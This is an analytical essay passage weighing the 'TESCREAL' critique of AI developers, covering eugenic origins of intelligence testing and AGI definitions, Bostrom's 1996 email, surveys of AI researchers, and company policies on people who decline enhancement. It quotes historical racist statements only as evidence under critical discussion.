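In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym describes something. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. But both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who constantly disagree but all believe in elections. Outsiders need to know these shared premises to follow the disagreement, but the premises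 don't amount to a creed. People can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven outlooks.

Gebru and Torres can answer this objection, because they say in the paper that these ideologies drive the race even though not everyone in it subscribes to them. An engineer may contribute to a goal that somebody else chose for reasons the engineer would reject. This is a fair reply about the race, but in making it they give up any claim about what the engineer values. Torres has since made the objection harder to answer. The abstract of Torres's later reference article, *TESCREAL*, refers to a "TESCREAL movement" and to "TESCREALism", which suggests that people joined something.

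Brennan also criticizes Torres for wanting to slow or stop technological innovation, because many people would die as a result. This criticism is irrelevant to whether Huxley influenced the Extropians, though it may be a good reason to reject Torres's politics.

James Hughes, who heads the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh made a political objection in 2023, before the *First Monday* paper appeared. They accused Torres and Gebru of reasoning like conspiracy theorists, by linking people through their acquaintances and funders, and of ignoring the left-wing supporters of each outlook. Hughes has long argued for a democratic transhumanism in which governments make enhancement available to everyone. Hughes and Sennesh returned to the subject in 2025 on the podcast Bungacast, in an episode titled *Are we living in fast times*.

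"Conspiracy" is too strong, because the ties Gebru and Torres describe are mostly public, and people can influence an industry without plotting. Gebru and Torres could also reply that left-wing futurists have little say in how the large AI companies spend their money. Hughes and Sennesh are right that a person can want radical enhancement and also care about people who can't afford it. But left-wing futurism can have eugenic ancestry too, since Muller, Haldane and Bernal were all on the left.

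Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, defends transhumanism against two recent books. He never mentions TESCREAL, but several of his arguments apply to it. He finds one of the books, Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, often conspiratorial in tone. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI a fantasy while demanding rules to stop companies from building it. Gebru and Torres can avoid that contradiction because most of the harms they describe come from trying to build superintelligent AI, and those could occur even if building it is impossible.

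In his most relevant argument, about people who stay as they are, Ćirković says critics wrongly assume that new forms of life drive out older ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds did well alongside mammals. He adds that most living transhumanists don't regard the extinction of ordinary humanity as necessary or desirable.

The biology is sound as far as it goes, and it counts against Galton's forecast that the gifted would displace everyone else. But some newcomers do drive out older species, as people did the dodo. People who decline enhancement will presumably also want more than survival, since a species can survive while many of its members are miserable.

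In the same essay, Ćirković argues that a humanism content with people as they are is unstable and must eventually give way to transhumanism or to hostility towards humanity. He also discusses the "Museum Fremen" in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, a minority who keep their people's old desert customs after the desert has turned green. He cites Herbert's disparaging portrayal of them to support his view that the greening was real development. This is only a remark about a novel, but he shows no interest in why anyone might have preferred the old way of life.

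### When an idea's origins matter

Judging a belief true or false only by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The eugenicist Galton devised the statistical idea of correlation, and Karl Pearson, also a eugenicist, developed it. Medical researchers use it every day without becoming eugenicists. Some critics of AI companies infer more from the origins of ideas than this allows. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some AI ethicists argue that the influence of these ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of research on aligning AI with human values.

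*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their language about utopia and apocalypse to theological and political arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. If the origins of Bostrom's ideas were enough to refute him, the same reasoning could refute Gebru and Torres.

They could rightly answer that they also cite present attitudes and harms. The origins of a belief are sometimes relevant too. Suppose there was a 0.9 probability that a eugenicist in 1912 would say intelligence is mostly inherited, whether or not it was true. Hearing him say it should then not change anyone's estimate. Learning where a belief came from can remove a reason for holding it, but it doesn't provide a reason to believe the opposite.

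An idea's origins matter most if nobody has checked the idea since. They also matter if a measure's original purpose still affects what it measures, or if the institution that began a practice continues it. A hospital that still used its 1920s form to decide which patients were "unfit" would have all three problems.

### From intelligence tests to definitions of AGI

Intelligence testing is the best place to apply these conditions, because some AI researchers have borrowed from it directly. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that performance on every test depends on one general ability, which he called *g*, and on something specific to that test.

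If he was right, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their correlations with *g*. Suppose classics, French, English and mathematics correlate with *g* at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Then classics and French should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and English and mathematics at 0.42. Pair the subjects differently, and classics and English should correlate at 0.63 and French and mathematics at 0.48. Both pairings give the same product:

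0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024

Real results often came close to this pattern. But in 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could appear without any general ability, provided each test drew on a large random selection of small abilities. The correlations are well established, but researchers still dispute their cause.

In 1912 Spearman and Bernard Hart imagined officials measuring the *g* of every child in the kingdom each year. They thought people might one day need a minimum score for the vote "and above all, for the right to have offspring". Galton had just given the examiners of Kantsaywhere the power to decide who could have children.

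The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised his 1905 test for a kinder purpose, to find children who needed extra help at school. In 1924, an American version gave Carrie Buck a mental age of nine, and Virginia used the result as evidence for sterilizing her.

Psychologists have since re-examined *g* thoroughly. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results and also found a general factor. So it would be a mistake to dismiss the correlations because of what Spearman wanted to do with them. Some people who believe that a score measures a person's worth have examined that belief much less closely. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* describes how people now promote old claims about race under the name "human biodiversity".

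The philosopher Stephen Cave connects this second idea to AI. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he describes how men who considered themselves more intelligent used that belief to justify ruling over women, colonized peoples and the poor. He thinks this history affects what people expect of machines, since anyone who believes that the cleverest should rule will expect a cleverer machine to take over. This may explain some of the fear of AI, but an AI could be dangerous whatever people believe about intelligence.

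In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement in the *Wall Street Journal*. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted the statement during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, and 51 other academics signed it. It describes intelligence as a very general ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn. It also reported differences in average IQ between racial groups and suggested that genes might be part of the cause.

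The borrowed sentence contains nothing about race or heredity. The Microsoft team used it to choose tasks to try, such as mathematics, programming and drawing a unicorn in code, and found that planning was a weak point. Citing that statement was careless, but it reveals little about who the team valued.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many others, draws more heavily on this history. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it using ten abilities, each worth 10%, from a standard theory of human intelligence. The theory is partly named after Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's and a committed eugenicist. GPT-4 scored 27% on the test and GPT-5 scored 57%.

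Psychologists designed these tests to compare people with one another, and the measure retains some of that purpose. People who are strong in one of these abilities tend to be strong in the others, but a machine may prove a difficult theorem and then fail at something a child can do, so adding up ten scores may hide large differences between them. Giving each ability 10% is also a choice about what matters, and the list leaves out kindness and manual skill. But the measure was designed to grade machines, and there is no sign that it was meant to grade people this way.

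Other definitions of AGI draw little on psychology. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". This standard may be more worrying for people who decline enhancement, because anyone who applies it to people will value them for the economic value of their work.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li compared IQ tests with AI benchmarks in *Making Intelligence* (2023). They argued that neither can be free of values, so researchers should state which values their tests contain. In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and a larger group urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They warned against presenting it as neutral and against excluding most of the people it would affect from deciding what it should be. Their criticism does not depend on what Spearman wrote about eugenics.

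In *Predatory Data* (2025), Anita Say Chan proposes another line of descent, from the prediction techniques of past eugenicists to those of large technology companies. Data & Society discussed the book with Gebru and Torres at a public event. As with correlation, a shared technique is weak evidence of shared values. A lender predicting who will repay a loan and an official predicting who will have "unfit" children may use similar statistics for very different purposes.

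### What one man's email can show

In 1996, as a student in London, Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' email list that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". He added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, as Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported. He also used a racial slur to illustrate how such a statement would sound to others. In a longer extract published by The College Fix, he said he did not dislike black people but thought they probably had a lower average IQ than people in general.

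Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the list's archives, and on January 9, 2023, he published the message himself in *Apology for an Old Email* and called it disgusting. He wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologized within 24 hours of sending it. He blamed unequal access to education, food and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He left open whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying that this was not his field.

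Bostrom's apology is clearest about the slur and how offensive the email was. His claim that the email did not represent his views "then or now" is harder to reconcile with the email itself, in which he said he thought the sentence was true. He also left the genetic question to others, which falls short of a retraction. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words as "reprehensible", according to a news report reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Oxford investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He published that finding beneath the apology.

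The email is good evidence of what Bostrom believed in 1996 and thought he could say on that list, but poor evidence about other people in AI, most of whom had no connection with the list. Somebody had been looking for embarrassing messages, and a search for the worst thing a person has written usually finds something bad. To judge the list as a whole, a researcher would need a random sample of its messages and another forum from the same years for comparison.

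The email also does not show what he thought about eugenics. The student newspaper Cherwell noted that it does not seem to mention the subject. In 2023 he said that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", and that he favoured wide parental choice, including some enhancements.

A paper Bostrom published in 2002 is better evidence of a link to eugenics. It listed "dysgenic pressures" among threats to humanity's future, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children for so long that the species became less intelligent. Galton had worried about much the same thing in Coventry. But Bostrom also gave reasons not to act on the worry, writing that measured IQ had been rising and that evolution was so slow that other developments would make the matter irrelevant.

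One way to test whether such a belief affected Bostrom's later work is to see whether his arguments hold without it. The main argument of *Superintelligence*, that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that are bad for us, does not depend on any claim about race or about who should have children. The book's discussion of selecting embryos for intelligence is closer to the old concerns of eugenics, though it relies on differences between siblings, not races. His clearest statement about people who decline enhancement is still the promise in the Transhumanist FAQ to respect their choice.

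### Asking AI researchers directly

Surveying many AI researchers is a better way to learn what they value. The biggest relevant survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023, they asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, and about 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

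That question can't be used to identify people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, because its wording already classes extinction as extremely bad. A question about particular dangers is more useful here. In response, 71% said that AI worsening inequality by benefiting some people far more than others deserved substantial or extreme concern. People who regarded those who lost out as unfit would presumably have been less concerned.

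The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed people about AGI for a report it published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and 82% thought that if private companies developed AGI, it should be publicly owned. The results are evidence against the idea that AI researchers in general are devoted to a race for AGI. They are weaker evidence about the few companies in that race, because those companies' staff were a small part of the sample.

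David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of American technology companies in 2017. About 82% supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, but they were much more hostile to regulation than other people with similar views on taxes. If AI company founders resemble this group, they may be quite willing to pay taxes to support the people they leave behind, but much less willing to let those people slow them down through regulation.

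*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines the language of AI executives and uses the term "techno-supremacy" for the belief that technology drives social change, that this change is good, and that technical solutions are better than any others. Someone who believes this will find refusal hard to understand. But executives choose their public words carefully, and studying them can't reveal how executives would treat a customer or employee who refused.

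None of these surveys includes a question about people who decline enhancement, and no published survey of AI developers seems to include one. A researcher could easily ask whether employers should be free to reject an equally qualified applicant who refuses a brain implant, and whether people who refuse deserve help if they fall behind. Asking doctors, lawyers and the general public the same questions would show whether AI developers' views are unusual.

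### What companies put in writing

Companies also publish rules for their models. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It also tells them to take seriously the views of people who would object to the models' actions, and to be wary of making the world's cultures more alike.

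If a user tells a model they don't want an implant, both sets of rules count against pressuring them to get one. But neither document discusses human enhancement, and both govern how a model treats people who use it or are affected by what it does. They don't require a bank or school that buys the model to keep staff available for people who would rather deal with a human.

Written commitments are also easier to make than to keep, and the companies can rewrite them. They are most useful when compared with what a company later does.

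### Two ways to scrutinize a developer

Suppose an outsider wants to know how OpenAI is likely to treat people who turn down what it makes. One approach is to study the beliefs of its founders and early funders and trace where those came from. The other is to read the company's policies and watch what it does. The two approaches catch different things, as a few cases show:

| Case | Intellectual ancestry | Stated policy and conduct |
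|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's interest in connecting brains to AI | Catches it early, from Altman's 2017 essay | Catches it in 2026, when OpenAI invests in Merge Labs |
| Harm to Kenyan workers who filtered text | Misses it | Catches it, once reporters interview the workers |
| Hiring software that rejects people unfairly, from a firm with no transhumanist ties | Misses it | Catches it, if applicants can get the evidence |
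| A researcher with an offensive past who now treats everyone fairly | Raises a false alarm | Clears them |
| A promise the company will drop under pressure | May give a reason for doubt | Catches it only afterwards |

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after employers using its system had rejected more than 100 of his applications. Mobley, who is black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. Looking for eugenicists in the company's past would not have helped him show that the tools discriminate. In 2025 a federal judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

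Intellectual ancestry is more useful as evidence when nobody can buy the technology yet. An implant that makes healthy people cleverer is not on sale, so there is no conduct to examine, and its backers' beliefs are most of the available evidence. Knowing the ancestry of those beliefs can help outsiders decide what to ask the backers, such as whether they think a person who refuses is making a mistake, and what they would owe that person. But their answers, and later their contracts and products, are better evidence than what they have read.

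An outsider can check whether people are able to refuse AI that is already in use. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by a computer. A researcher could apply for a loan or a job at a hundred companies that use AI, ask each for a human decision, and record how many agree, how long they take, and whether applicants who ask do worse than those who don't.
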